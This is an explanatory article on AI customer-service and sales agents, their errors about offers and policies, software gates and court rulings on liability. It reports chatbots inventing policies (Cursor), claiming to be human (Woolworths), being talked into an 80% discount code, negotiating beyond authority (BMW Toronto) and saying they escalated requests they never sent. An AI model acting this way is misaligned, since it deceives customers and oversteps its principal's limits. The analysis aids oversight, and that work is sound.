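# AI agents that act for businesses and people in sales and customer service: their errors and their supervision

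## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a business with its customers?

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that talks to customers on behalf of a business or a person, called the principal. It may also take actions for the principal, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. The words "agent" and "principal" come from the law, where an agent has long meant somebody who acts for somebody else, such as a broker or a shop assistant. A customer-facing agent is also an agent in the computer scientist's sense, a program that works out its own next step and operates other software to carry it out.

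Businesses have automated customer service for decades with interactive voice response (IVR), the telephone menus in which callers press 1 for billing. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes these menus as fixed decision trees, which follow the company's procedure but frustrate callers because they are inflexible. Today's customer-facing agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that produces new text in response to its input. Such a model can handle a request that nobody foresaw, in the customer's own words, but it can also depart from the procedure, which a telephone menu cannot do.

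### Informing, committing and acting

An agent can do three things for its principal. It can inform customers, for example by telling them where a parcel is. It can make commitments, which are statements a customer can reasonably take as binding the principal, such as a price, a refund or a deadline. It can also act, by operating the principal's software to move money or change a record. Airbnb's support assistant, for example, both informs and acts. According to a company statement quoted by the trade site ShortTermRentalz, it tailors its answers to the customer's reservation and lets the customer cancel or change dates from inside the chat.

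The line between informing and committing depends less on the wording than on the customer's situation. "You can return it within 30 days" is general information to somebody who is browsing. To somebody who buys on the strength of it, the same sentence is a commitment. (Whether the business must then honour it depends partly on apparent authority, the legal rule that can hold a principal to the word of an agent whom it has made to look authorised.)

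The language model produces both as sentences in a reply. To take an action, such as making a refund, it has to send a request to other software, which can record the request, check it and refuse it.

### Service agents, selling agents and likenesses

The most familiar form is the service agent, which answers questions and handles complaints, returns and changes by chat, email or telephone. A telephone agent can be the same text system with two programs added, one that turns the caller's speech into text for the agent and another that reads the agent's reply aloud. Observe.AI, the company where Balaji and colleagues work, runs agents built this way in its clients' contact centres, and they handle more than 6,000 calls a day.

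A selling or negotiating agent recommends products, quotes terms and tries to close a sale. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *COMPLIBENCH* that companies deploy agents for sales, support and after-sales work, sometimes to assist human staff and sometimes to replace them in the conversation. The principal has to give a negotiating agent some discretion over terms, because the agent can't negotiate if only one price is permitted. The principal can also be a buyer, such as a private person who sends an agent to haggle over a used car.

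An agent that helps customers can also sell to them. Airbnb plans to start rolling out a travel-planning agent in the first half of 2027, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026). The agent is meant to help customers pick a destination, compare homes and eventually book them.

A likeness is an AI-generated face, voice or persona modelled on a real, identifiable person. For example, an estate agent's video double might answer buyers' questions at midnight, or a company founder's cloned voice might ring customers back. A likeness can do service or sales work using the same underlying technology. It may also lead customers to believe that the real person is vouching for what they are told. That person has a stake in what the likeness tells people, even when the principal is the person's employer.

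### How many businesses use them

Few official statistics count customer-facing agents separately. The closest figures come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on responses from 9,251 businesses and organisations in April and early May. In the previous twelve months, 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services, and 28.2% of those had used it for virtual agents or chat bots. That works out to about 5.4% of all businesses, up from roughly 3% a year earlier. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the same calculation gives about 14%. The category does not separate bots that talk to customers from bots that serve a firm's own staff, so the share with a customer-facing agent is probably lower.

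*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. About half of those firms used it in sales and marketing. These figures include many uses besides agents, such as a shop owner drafting an advertisement with a chatbot.

AI agents can handle a large share of customer support at a company that has committed to the technology. Airbnb's assistant resolved about 40% of all customer support issues without a person in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33% the quarter before, according to analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Airbnb (2026) had already reported over 40% in its shareholder letter for the first quarter, but only for guests who contacted support through the assistant, a smaller group. The share of issues resolved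 without a person also doesn't measure whether customers got the right answer.

Customers' habits have changed more slowly than companies' plans. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found no statistically significant change since 2022 in customers' use of companies' chatbots, but their use of outside AI tools during service interactions nearly doubled over the past year. So some of the people who write to a company's agent may already have asked a different AI system what the company owes them.

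### One message, step by step

An invented retailer will serve as the example from here on. Larkfield is an online shop that sells small electronics, and its customer-facing agent answers the chat window on its website. Larkfield has four rules:

- It refunds a purchase within 30 days of delivery.
- It does not refund opened headphones.
- The agent may give a customer up to $20 in credit, for instance to make up for a delay.
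- Any larger credit goes to a manager, who decides.

On 20 March a customer named Ana writes that she wants to return a speaker and get her $80 back. She adds that it came a week late and that she thinks $50 in credit would be fair for the trouble.

Before Ana's message reaches the model, Larkfield's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that Ana does not see. They specify that the model is answering for Larkfield, what tone it should take and which tools it can use. A tool is a function in another program that the model can request by name, such as one that fetches an order or one that pays a refund.

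The system prompt comes with a policy document, the written rules about what the principal offers and allows. Yang and colleagues collected real companies' guidelines as the starting point for their benchmark (a standard set of test cases) and sorted them into three kinds. Universal rules apply throughout the conversation, such as always showing empathy. Workflows lay out the steps for one kind of request, such as booking a flight. Conditional rules require an action when something specific happens, such as transferring customers immediately when they ask for a human. Larkfield's document would contain all three kinds. Returning a speaker is a workflow (find the order, check the date, pay the refund), and the rule about credit above $20 is conditional.

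Four rules fit easily into a prompt, but a company with hundreds of pages of terms usually relies on retrieval. Search software compares the customer's message with the stored documents, picks the passages that seem most relevant, and adds only those to the prompt. For Ana, it should pick the passages on returns and on late delivery. If the search misses a relevant passage, the model answers without it.

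Now the model needs facts about Ana's order, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the order look-up function and her order number. Larkfield's software, not the model, searches the database and returns the result as more text: one speaker, $80, promised for 22 February, delivered on 1 March. A well-built system will have checked by then that the person in the chat is the customer on the order.

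The model now has the rules and the record, so it can work out an answer. The speaker qualifies because it was delivered nineteen days ago and the rule about headphones does not apply. The parcel came a week late, so some credit would be reasonable, but $50 is more than the agent may give. The model drafts a reply saying this and makes a second tool call, to the refund function, with the order number and the amount. The agent should send the reply only after the refund function confirms the payment. If it sent the reply earlier and the payment then failed, it would have told Ana something false.

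The agent should escalate Ana's remaining request, for the $50, which means handing the decision, or the whole conversation, to a person. It sends a manager a note with the order, the length of the delay and the sum Ana asked for.

The agent replies to Ana, "I've refunded $80 for the speaker to your card. I'm sorry it came a week late. I can't approve a $50 credit myself, so I've passed your request to a manager, who will decide and write to you." The agent handled the whole exchange correctly. It informed Ana about the state of her request, acted once within the rules, and made no commitment that Larkfield has not authorised. If it had added that the manager would surely agree, or would answer by tomorrow, it would have made an unauthorised commitment, because neither is in the policy document.

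### Which rules are only text, and which the software enforces

The system prompt, the policy document and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text, which it usually follows but is not forced to. Its reply goes to the customer as written unless the principal adds a separate check. Software can enforce a rule when the model relies on another program, such as for a look-up, a refund, a credit or a hand-over to a manager, but only if the principal has built those tools to do so. If Larkfield's refund function pays any amount on any order, the 30-day rule is only an instruction in the prompt, even though a payment system carries out the refund. A refund function that checks the delivery date before it pays contains a policy gate, which is ordinary software that blocks an agent's action unless written conditions are met.

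| Larkfield's rule | As text only | With enforcement in software |
|---|---|---|
| Refund within 30 days of delivery | The model compares the dates | The refund function reads the delivery date from the order and refuses after day 30 |
| No refund on opened headphones | The model asks the customer and applies the rule | The refund function holds any refund on headphones until the warehouse has inspected the box |
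| Up to $20 in credit | The model keeps to the figure in its prompt | The credit function rejects larger amounts |
| Larger credit goes to a manager | The model chooses to escalate | The credit function puts the request in the manager's queue |

Even simple gates take some thought. A credit function that checks each payment separately would let an agent give a customer $20 three times, so it has to add up what the customer has already received. An order record doesn't show whether anyone has opened the box, so Larkfield has to wait for the warehouse to check or take the customer's word.

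Balaji and colleagues built the same procedures using two designs, which they call static-prompt and dynamic-prompt. Their loan example has a fixed order: verify the applicant's identity, evaluate credit, assess finances, assess risk, and decide. The static-prompt design puts the whole procedure into one long prompt as if-then statements and gives the model every tool from the start. The model can therefore skip the risk assessment and approve the loan, which gives the applicant what they wanted but breaks the lender's rules. In the dynamic-prompt design, a separate program called the orchestrator keeps track of the current step and gives the model only that step's instructions and tools. It reads the result of each tool call and selects the next step by a written condition, such as whether the risk level is acceptable. The model cannot approve a loan early because it does not yet have the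 tool to do so.

Balaji and colleagues read through low-scoring test conversations and found that the static agents often continued after a tool had failed or a customer had left something out, whereas the dynamic ones stopped. Their employer uses the dynamic design commercially and the models they tested are now old, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current systems, though the difference in construction does. Agents of both designs sometimes filled in a tool call with a sample value from the tool's description instead of the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 for an applicant who had given 720. The orchestrator did not remove this error, since it controls which step comes next but the model still supplies the contents.

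The model still writes the reply, so it could tell Ana that her $50 credit is on its way. Larkfield's credit function would block the payment, but Ana would already have read the promise.

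## What mistakes do these agents make about offers and policies, and why?

Customer-facing agents make eight kinds of error about what a principal offers and allows. One is promising credit that the shop's software will not issue. The table illustrates each kind with a line that Larkfield's agent might write.

| Kind of error | Larkfield's agent writes | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | "We exchange sale items, but we don't refund them." | Larkfield has no rule about sale items. |
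| Outdated or misread policy | "You have 14 days to return it," or "You have 30 days from the day you ordered." | Larkfield gave up its 14-day limit last year, and the 30 days run from delivery. |
| Correct policy, wrong case | "You've opened the box, so I can't refund the speaker." | The rule about opened boxes covers only headphones. |
| Wrong price | "The larger speaker is $95." | The price went up to $110 on Monday. |
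| Unauthorised concession | "I've added $50 in credit to your account." | The agent may give up to $20. |
| Promise of action never carried out | "I've passed your request to a manager." | The agent sent nothing to anybody. |
| Omitted condition | "Yes, you can return headphones within 30 days." | Larkfield refunds them only if the customer has not opened them. |
| False claim to be human | "I'm Sophie, and I've worked here for six years." | The customer is writing to a language model. |

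Some of these errors cost the principal money, and others cost the customer money. Larkfield pays for a $50 credit that the agent grants by mistake, and will see it in its accounts. But a customer who is wrongly refused an $80 refund may simply leave, and the accounts won't show that Larkfield should have paid. A business that learns of its agent's errors from its losses will therefore find mostly those that favored the customer.

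### Old text, missing text and failed searches

Several of these errors begin before the model writes anything. Suppose Larkfield extended its return period from 14 days to 30 but left the old terms in its document store. A search for "returns" may find both versions, and unless the passages are dated, the model has no good way to tell which is current.

Early in 2026, customers reported that Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, had begun talking about its mother. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of deeper problems with how companies introduce AI. One person on X wrote that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person", according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Woolworths said that an employee had written Olive's lines about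 birthdays several years earlier to give it a more personal touch, Black Belt News Network reported, and the company has now removed them. This explains the talk about its mother better than the reported claim to be a real person, for which the only evidence is a secondhand post.

An agent can also falsely claim to be human without a script telling it to. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, including many support emails signed with a first name, so a model is likely to continue such an email with "I'm Sophie". Principals add to the problem when they give an agent a human name and personality but don't tell it what to answer when a customer asks whether it is a person.

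Prices change more often than policies, so a copied price soon goes out of date. Over60 reported that checks on Olive found it sometimes quoted prices that did not match the Woolworths website, even for everyday groceries, while getting others right. Woolworths said it was looking into it. An old copy of the price list would produce that mixture of right and wrong answers, though other faults could too. At Larkfield, the remedy would be for the agent to fetch each price from the shop's database when the customer asks.

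Agents often omit a condition because their search didn't retrieve it. Suppose Larkfield's 30-day rule is on its general returns page, but the exception for opened headphones is on a page about audio products. A customer asks, "Can I send my headphones back?" The search retrieves only the general page, and the model reads it correctly and answers yes, without mentioning the exception. Putting the whole policy document in the prompt would prevent the missed search, but the model would still have to connect the rule to an exception on a different page.

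The model can also apply the right rule to the wrong facts. If Ana mentions that she has opened the box, the model may apply the passage about opened headphones to her speaker, because that passage is the closest match to her words. If she has two orders, the model may read the delivery date of the wrong one.

### Cursor's one-device rule

The best-known invented policy came from a company that sells AI software. In April 2025, Anysphere, the start-up that makes the coding program Cursor, had an AI agent answering support emails. Some users noticed that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers, a serious nuisance for programmers who work on several machines. When one of them wrote to support, the agent, under the name "Sam", replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). The email described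 "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. It told several customers about the supposed change, according to a New York Times report listed under *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database.

The user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and the story spread quickly. Developers called the supposed rule "asinine", and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, though it is unknown how many did.

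Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then wrote on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy." He said that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines, and he blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He also said the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts. On Hacker News he apologised again and said that AI-assisted replies were the first filter for support email, that the company now labelled them as AI, and that it had refunded the developer who raised the issue. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* excerpts The Register's report of these details. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted extra sessions on slow connections,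 and Cursor has since fixed it.

The bot probably invented a policy because it had no information about the bug. The company's own engineers had not yet found the fault, so no document could have described it. The customer's message still called for a reason, and a language model produces text that plausibly follows from its input. Support emails often explain a restriction by citing a rule, and many subscription services do limit the number of devices. A one-device rule was therefore a much likelier continuation than a race condition that nobody had written about. If the bot also had some notice of the recent change to session security, that would have made such a rule even more likely. This is an inference from how language models work, but it fits the email closely, including its mention of security.

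Retrieval doesn't help much with such a question. Search software usually returns the nearest passages it has, whether or not they contain the answer. Companies also rarely state that a rule doesn't exist. Larkfield's document doesn't say that sale items are refundable like everything else, so an agent searching it for a rule on sale items finds nothing to stop it from making one up. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that AI without the right constraints will "fill in gaps with unsupported information".

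A good reply to the Cursor user would have been something like "I can't find any rule that limits devices, and I don't know why this is happening, so I've asked an engineer to look." To give that reply, the agent needs instructions that let it say when it doesn't know, and a working way to reach an engineer. The invented rule did further damage because customers who believe a company logs them out on purpose have no reason to report a bug.

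### Agreeing too easily

Other errors come from a tendency to give customers what they want. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on ratings of its replies from people or other models. Raters tend to like replies that are agreeable and sound helpful, so this training can also teach a model to give in when it should hold firm. Developers know this and train against it, but how much of the tendency remains varies by model. In customer service, the tendency would make an agent more likely to offer extra credit, say yes without stating the conditions, or make a comforting promise.

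Promises of actions that are never carried out also have a more mechanical cause. The model can write "I've passed your request to a manager" without making the tool call that would send it. It can write this even when its principal has given it no tool for reaching a manager, because a helpful shop assistant would say it at that point.

An agent can give in to pressure from a customer, as a small British online shop's chatbot did. It answered customers from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. and, by the owner's account, had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour with it. He had it demonstrate its skill with percentages, asked about percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed. According to the owner's remarks, reported by dev.ua, the chatbot made up a promotional code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The customer placed an order worth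 thousands of pounds, which the owner cancelled, according to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The customer threatened to sue, and the owner later said he had refunded the money.

The story comes from the owner's social media post, and he had good reason to portray the customer as a trickster. But the conversation could plausibly have gone as he described. At each turn, the software typically sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far. The instructions make up most of that text at the start, but after an hour most of it is talk about discounts, including the model's own offers. Once the transcript includes a 25% discount, a bigger one is less of a departure from the preceding text than it would have been at the start. In long conversations, software may also summarize older messages to save space, and the summary may leave out a condition that the agent mentioned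 early on.

The code did not work, because the model had written a string of characters that only looked like a promotional code, and the shop's software did not recognise it. The agent could promise a discount but not grant one, and the promise was enough to start a dispute. (Anthropic's staff also talked an experimental shopkeeper agent into discounts.) A customer does not need a trick like this, either. Ana might just ask for her $50 three times, a little more angrily each time.

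### A buy-back offer in Toronto

In 2026 Zack Giacomelli found that his 2021 BMW X3 needed expensive repairs, and he asked BMW Toronto, the dealership that had sold it to him, whether it would buy the car back. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" replied by text message, confirmed how much he still owed on his car loan, and offered exactly that amount, C$27,162.79 (about US$19,386, according to The Drive). Giacomelli was happy with the offer but tried a higher figure to see what would happen. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, which draws on the original report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, gives that figure as C$28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives it as C$28,000. Quinn answered that it sounded reasonable, said "the team" would consider it, and proposed that they "lock in today at 3:30".

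Moments later a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake. The real offer was C$20,000, which would have left Giacomelli more than C$7,000 short of paying off his loan. After CBC contacted the dealership, it agreed to honour the original offer of C$27,162.79.

A business that regrets a deal has an obvious motive to call it a computer error. The fair way to tell whether Quinn made an error or only an offer the dealership later regretted is to look at what the dealership had decided when Quinn sent the message.

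The best evidence of an error is that the offer matched the loan balance to the cent. A loan balance depends on the purchase price, the interest and the payments so far, not on what a five-year-old car in the repair shop is worth today, so a valuation is very unlikely to match it exactly. The dealership's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee had miscommunicated and Quinn had therefore mistaken the loan balance for the dealership's offer, which fits this evidence.

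There are reasons for doubt. Dealers sometimes buy a car by clearing the owner's loan, and Quinn's description of the deal, "no money owing, and no cash back", made sense as an offer of that kind. The dealership gave the C$20,000 figure after it had decided to withdraw. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), a trade editorial, puts the offer at about $7,000 more than the car was worth, but that is the gap between the two offers, so it is probably not a separate valuation. No record from before the message that would settle the question, such as a manager's note with the approved price, has come to light.

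The first offer looks like a real mistake about the price, but the AI may not have made it. If Shadbolt is right, a person gave Quinn the wrong number and Quinn passed it on, as a human assistant with the same note might have done. Canadian Auto Dealer attributes the confusion to the chatbot and argues that the dealership should have had a person check a firm offer before it went out.

An employee's slip about the loan balance does not explain Quinn's response to the counter-offer. Shadbolt said that Quinn was only supposed to relay offers that people had made, never to negotiate, but Quinn negotiated by telling a customer that a higher price sounded reasonable. The dealership has since decided that only employees will present buy-back offers, and it is making changes so that customers know when they are dealing with AI.

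Giacomelli could not have seen any of this from the messages, which gave him a name, an exact sum and an appointment. BMW Toronto backed down before anyone ruled on whether it had to. A Canadian tribunal had, however, already held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds.

### When the policy has no single answer

These cases count as mistakes only if a right answer existed. Sometimes the written policy does not settle the question, and what looks like a mistake is one of several reasonable readings. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) investigates how often this happens in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. An agent fails the benchmark if its actions differ from a single approved series.

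One clause in the airline policy allows a $50 certificate per passenger when a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the booking. The agent can offer it "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". If a customer asks for compensation for a delay but wants to keep the booking, a strict reading rules out the certificate because nobody has changed or cancelled anything. The benchmark's approved answer treats the clause as a description of the usual order of events, so the customer can have the certificate. Two test tasks depended on this clause. The models Cao tested mostly read it strictly and matched the approved answer once in 24 attempts.

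Cao first audited the airline and retail policies, using AI assistance under human direction and without looking at any agent's behaviour. He went through them asking whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases, combined clearly with other clauses, and relied on something unstated. He found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. In the second stage, he examined tasks that agents had failed. He counted a task as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or silent, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision.

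The agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Loopholes affected seven of the airline tasks and none of the retail ones. The models succeeded in 37% of attempts on those seven tasks, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks. The same model was also more likely to pass one of the seven on one attempt and fail it on another.

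| Model | Success on the 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

The overall gap is weaker evidence that loopholes lowered scores than it appears. The second stage concentrated on tasks with at least one failure, so the affected tasks would tend to have lower scores even if loopholes made no difference. For Kimi and Mistral, the gap is only about one and a half attempts out of 28. GPT-5's gap is much larger, and Cao argues that this is evidence that the seven tasks were not merely hard, since the strongest model should then have had the smallest gap. He found that GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, which lowered its score on tasks where the approved answer was to refuse.

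In Cao's figures, loopholes explain at most about 17% of the airline failures. The three models failed about 305 of their 600 airline attempts, and 53 of those failures were on the seven affected tasks. Some of the 53 may have been plain mistakes. He points out that the existing tasks involve only some of the loopholes, so a wider set of customers could run into more of them.

The benchmark's maintainers provided the clearest sign that the policy was at fault. In the next version, τ³-bench, they independently revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had picked out. They changed the customers' instructions or the approved actions in individual tasks but left the policy alone. In two of the tasks, a customer with a basic economy ticket, which does not allow flight changes, upgrades to a better cabin and then asks to change the flight. The policy does not settle whether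 this is allowed, and in the revised benchmark the correct action is to allow the change in one task and refuse it in the other.

The retail policy had gaps too, but the software closed them. For example, the policy does not specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject any further change, including cancellation. The retail tools contain 32 such checks and the airline tools 18. The airline policy states that the software does not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation. Cao suspects that complicated policies are harder to build into software and so leave more to the agent. He had only two policies to compare, so he could not separate the effect of complexity from the effect of weak checks.

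Even Larkfield's four short rules are ambiguous in places. "Within 30 days of delivery" could mean that the customer must request the refund by day 30, that the customer must post the parcel by then, or that the parcel must reach the warehouse by then. The $20 limit on credit could apply to each order or to each customer. If a customer posts a speaker on day 29 and it arrives on day 32, one agent might give a refund and another might refuse. Larkfield could not show from its policy document that either agent had made a mistake.

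## Is the business bound by what its agent says?

A business is usually bound by what its agent says, though not by any single rule. A customer who acted on an agent's wrong answer can argue from contract, apparent authority, negligent misrepresentation or consumer law, and the choice affects what they have to prove and how much they get. The table gives the usual form of each argument in common-law countries such as Canada, England and the United States, though details vary.

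| Argument | What the customer must show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The agent made a definite offer, the customer accepted it, and each side gave something in return | The principal keeps the promise or pays what it was worth |
| Apparent authority | The principal's own words or conduct made the agent look authorised, and the customer reasonably relied on that | The contract holds as if the principal had authorised it |
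| Negligent misrepresentation | The principal owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Money that puts the customer where they would have been without the statement |
| Consumer law on misleading statements | The statement was likely to mislead an ordinary consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made | An order to stop, and in some places a refund, damages or a fine |

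The remedies can differ a good deal in value. Suppose Larkfield's agent tells a shopper that an $80 speaker comes with $50 in credit, and she buys it for that reason. Larkfield owes her the $50 under contract law, but for misrepresentation it may owe her nothing, because she has a speaker worth the $80 she would otherwise have kept.

Ana, who asked for $50 after her speaker came late, would have a weaker contract claim even if the agent had agreed. She had already bought the speaker, so the agent's promise looks more like a promise of a gift, which common-law courts generally don't enforce. She would have to show that she gave something in return, such as an agreement to drop a complaint about the delay, or that she acted on the promise in a way that would make withdrawing it unfair.

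In the dispute over the BMW in Toronto, the owner replied to the chatbot's offer with a higher figure. In common-law countries a counter-offer normally ends the original offer, and the chatbot said only that "the team" would consider the higher figure, which wasn't an acceptance. Unless a court read his reply as only an enquiry, the owner may have had no contract when the dealership withdrew.

### Whose authority?

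Apparent authority matters when an agent exceeds its instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told it to do and what it reasonably understands to be necessary for the job. Larkfield's agent has actual authority to give $20 in credit but not $50. Apparent authority, which some countries call ostensible authority, depends instead on what the customer could see. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the principal must have represented, by words or conduct, that the agent had the power, and the customer must have reasonably relied on that representation. An agent can't create this authority merely by claiming to have it.

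Hinojosa argues that a business makes such a representation when it puts a chatbot in an official customer-service window under its own brand. The customer can't see the policy document, so she can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one.

Agency law fits AI agents awkwardly because it was written for people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply apparent authority without recognising the software as a person. But a court may not need the doctrine. If the chatbot is only an instrument, its messages are the business's own, and the business can hardly argue that it lacked authority to send them.

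### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Almost everybody cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, not on contract or apparent authority.

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

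Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day, booked the return flight five days later, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat the following February, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Taken literally, this would also free an airline from liability for what its human staff say. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's description of the argument, although *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes it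 as the airline's own. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was responsible for it as for any other page.

Rivers then found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He based this finding on very few facts about what the airline did or failed to do. He reasoned that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

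The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. An Air Canada employee had said that fare was about $380 each way (all sums here are Canadian), and the airline offered no other figure. Moffatt claimed $880, treating $380 as the full price. Rivers added taxes and airport charges to the $380, which reduced the claim. He also made two small arithmetic mistakes.

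| | Tribunal's figure | Correct sum of its own components |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Outbound flight at the bereavement fare | $474.23 | $464.23 |
| Return flight at the bereavement fare | $505.25 | $505.25 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Both slips favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $20 too little. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the award came to $812.02. Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered, but there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

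The ruling binds no other court, and it left much untested. Rivers decided it on written submissions from a customer without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee. Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage but never produced them, so he did not have to decide whether a contract term could have protected it. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may well have come from a script that someone wrote. It is easier to find a business careless for a sentence its own staff wrote than for one that a language model produced once.

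### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in December 2025. In June 2025, a man had asked a general-purpose AI app about a university. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that he asked for a sibling's application. The app gave him wrong information about a campus and stuck to it when he objected. It then told him that he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

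The court dismissed the claim and nobody appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the reasoning from the court's published summary. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot form an intention to be bound. The promise did not express the developer's intention either, because the developer had not used the app to convey any offer of compensation. The user also could not reasonably treat the promise as a commitment by the company, because the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain.

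On the remaining issue, the false information itself, the court held that generative AI is a service and not a product, so the user had to prove fault and could not rely on strict product liability. It found no fault because the developer had displayed conspicuous warnings that answers might be wrong and had used the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy. The user had also failed to show harm, since the false information had not affected his later decisions, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports.

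The two rulings do not conflict in their results. The Hangzhou user would have lost in British Columbia too, because he had not lost anything by relying on the tool's answer. Moffatt would have had a much better case in Hangzhou than this user had. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about flying with the airline, while the Chinese developer offered a tool for writing and looking things up. Moffatt also spent money in reliance on the chatbot's answer.

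The distinction between a merchant's service channel and a general assistant isn't entirely clear, though. The promise of 100,000 yuan concerned the developer's own obligations and appeared in its own app. A user who asks the same app for a refund of his subscription might reasonably expect the developer to honor the answer. But in this case the developer had done nothing to suggest that the app could settle claims against it, and that counted against the user.

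Some accounts overstate the scope of the ruling. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, summarises it as holding that AI cannot act as an agent or representative. According to King & Wood Mallesons, the court rejected that role for this app in the specific circumstances of the case, and also considered whether the developer had used the app as a tool to convey its intention. A shop that instructs a chatbot to quote its return terms is using the chatbot in that way.

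In *AI客服承诺不实怎么办*, 齐 (2026) reports that the China Consumers Association, an official body that handles complaints nationally, also distinguishes between a merchant's own AI agent and a third party's general assistant. It regards the agent's output as part of the merchant's service, but usually doesn't count the assistant's answers as the merchant's promises. One complaint concerned a used-car platform whose agent, Xiaogua, told a buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees. After he paid a 2,000 yuan deposit, the sales staff asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer.

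北京日报's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026), a newspaper article on whether an online shop's AI promises count, gives a fuller test from Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court. A reply from the shop's official agent can become part of the sales contract if it promises something definite, such as a full refund for goods damaged in transport, but not if it only says "We'll do our best to sort it out". The shop also may not be bound if the answer was obviously wrong and the customer knew or should have known that. Li's explanation would fit both rulings, though it is not itself a judgment.

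The Hangzhou court's remark about reliance is harder to limit to that case. If nobody can reasonably rely on generative AI because its output is uncertain, customers couldn't reasonably rely on a shop's agent either, since it may run on the same model.

### The clinic's chatbot in Germany

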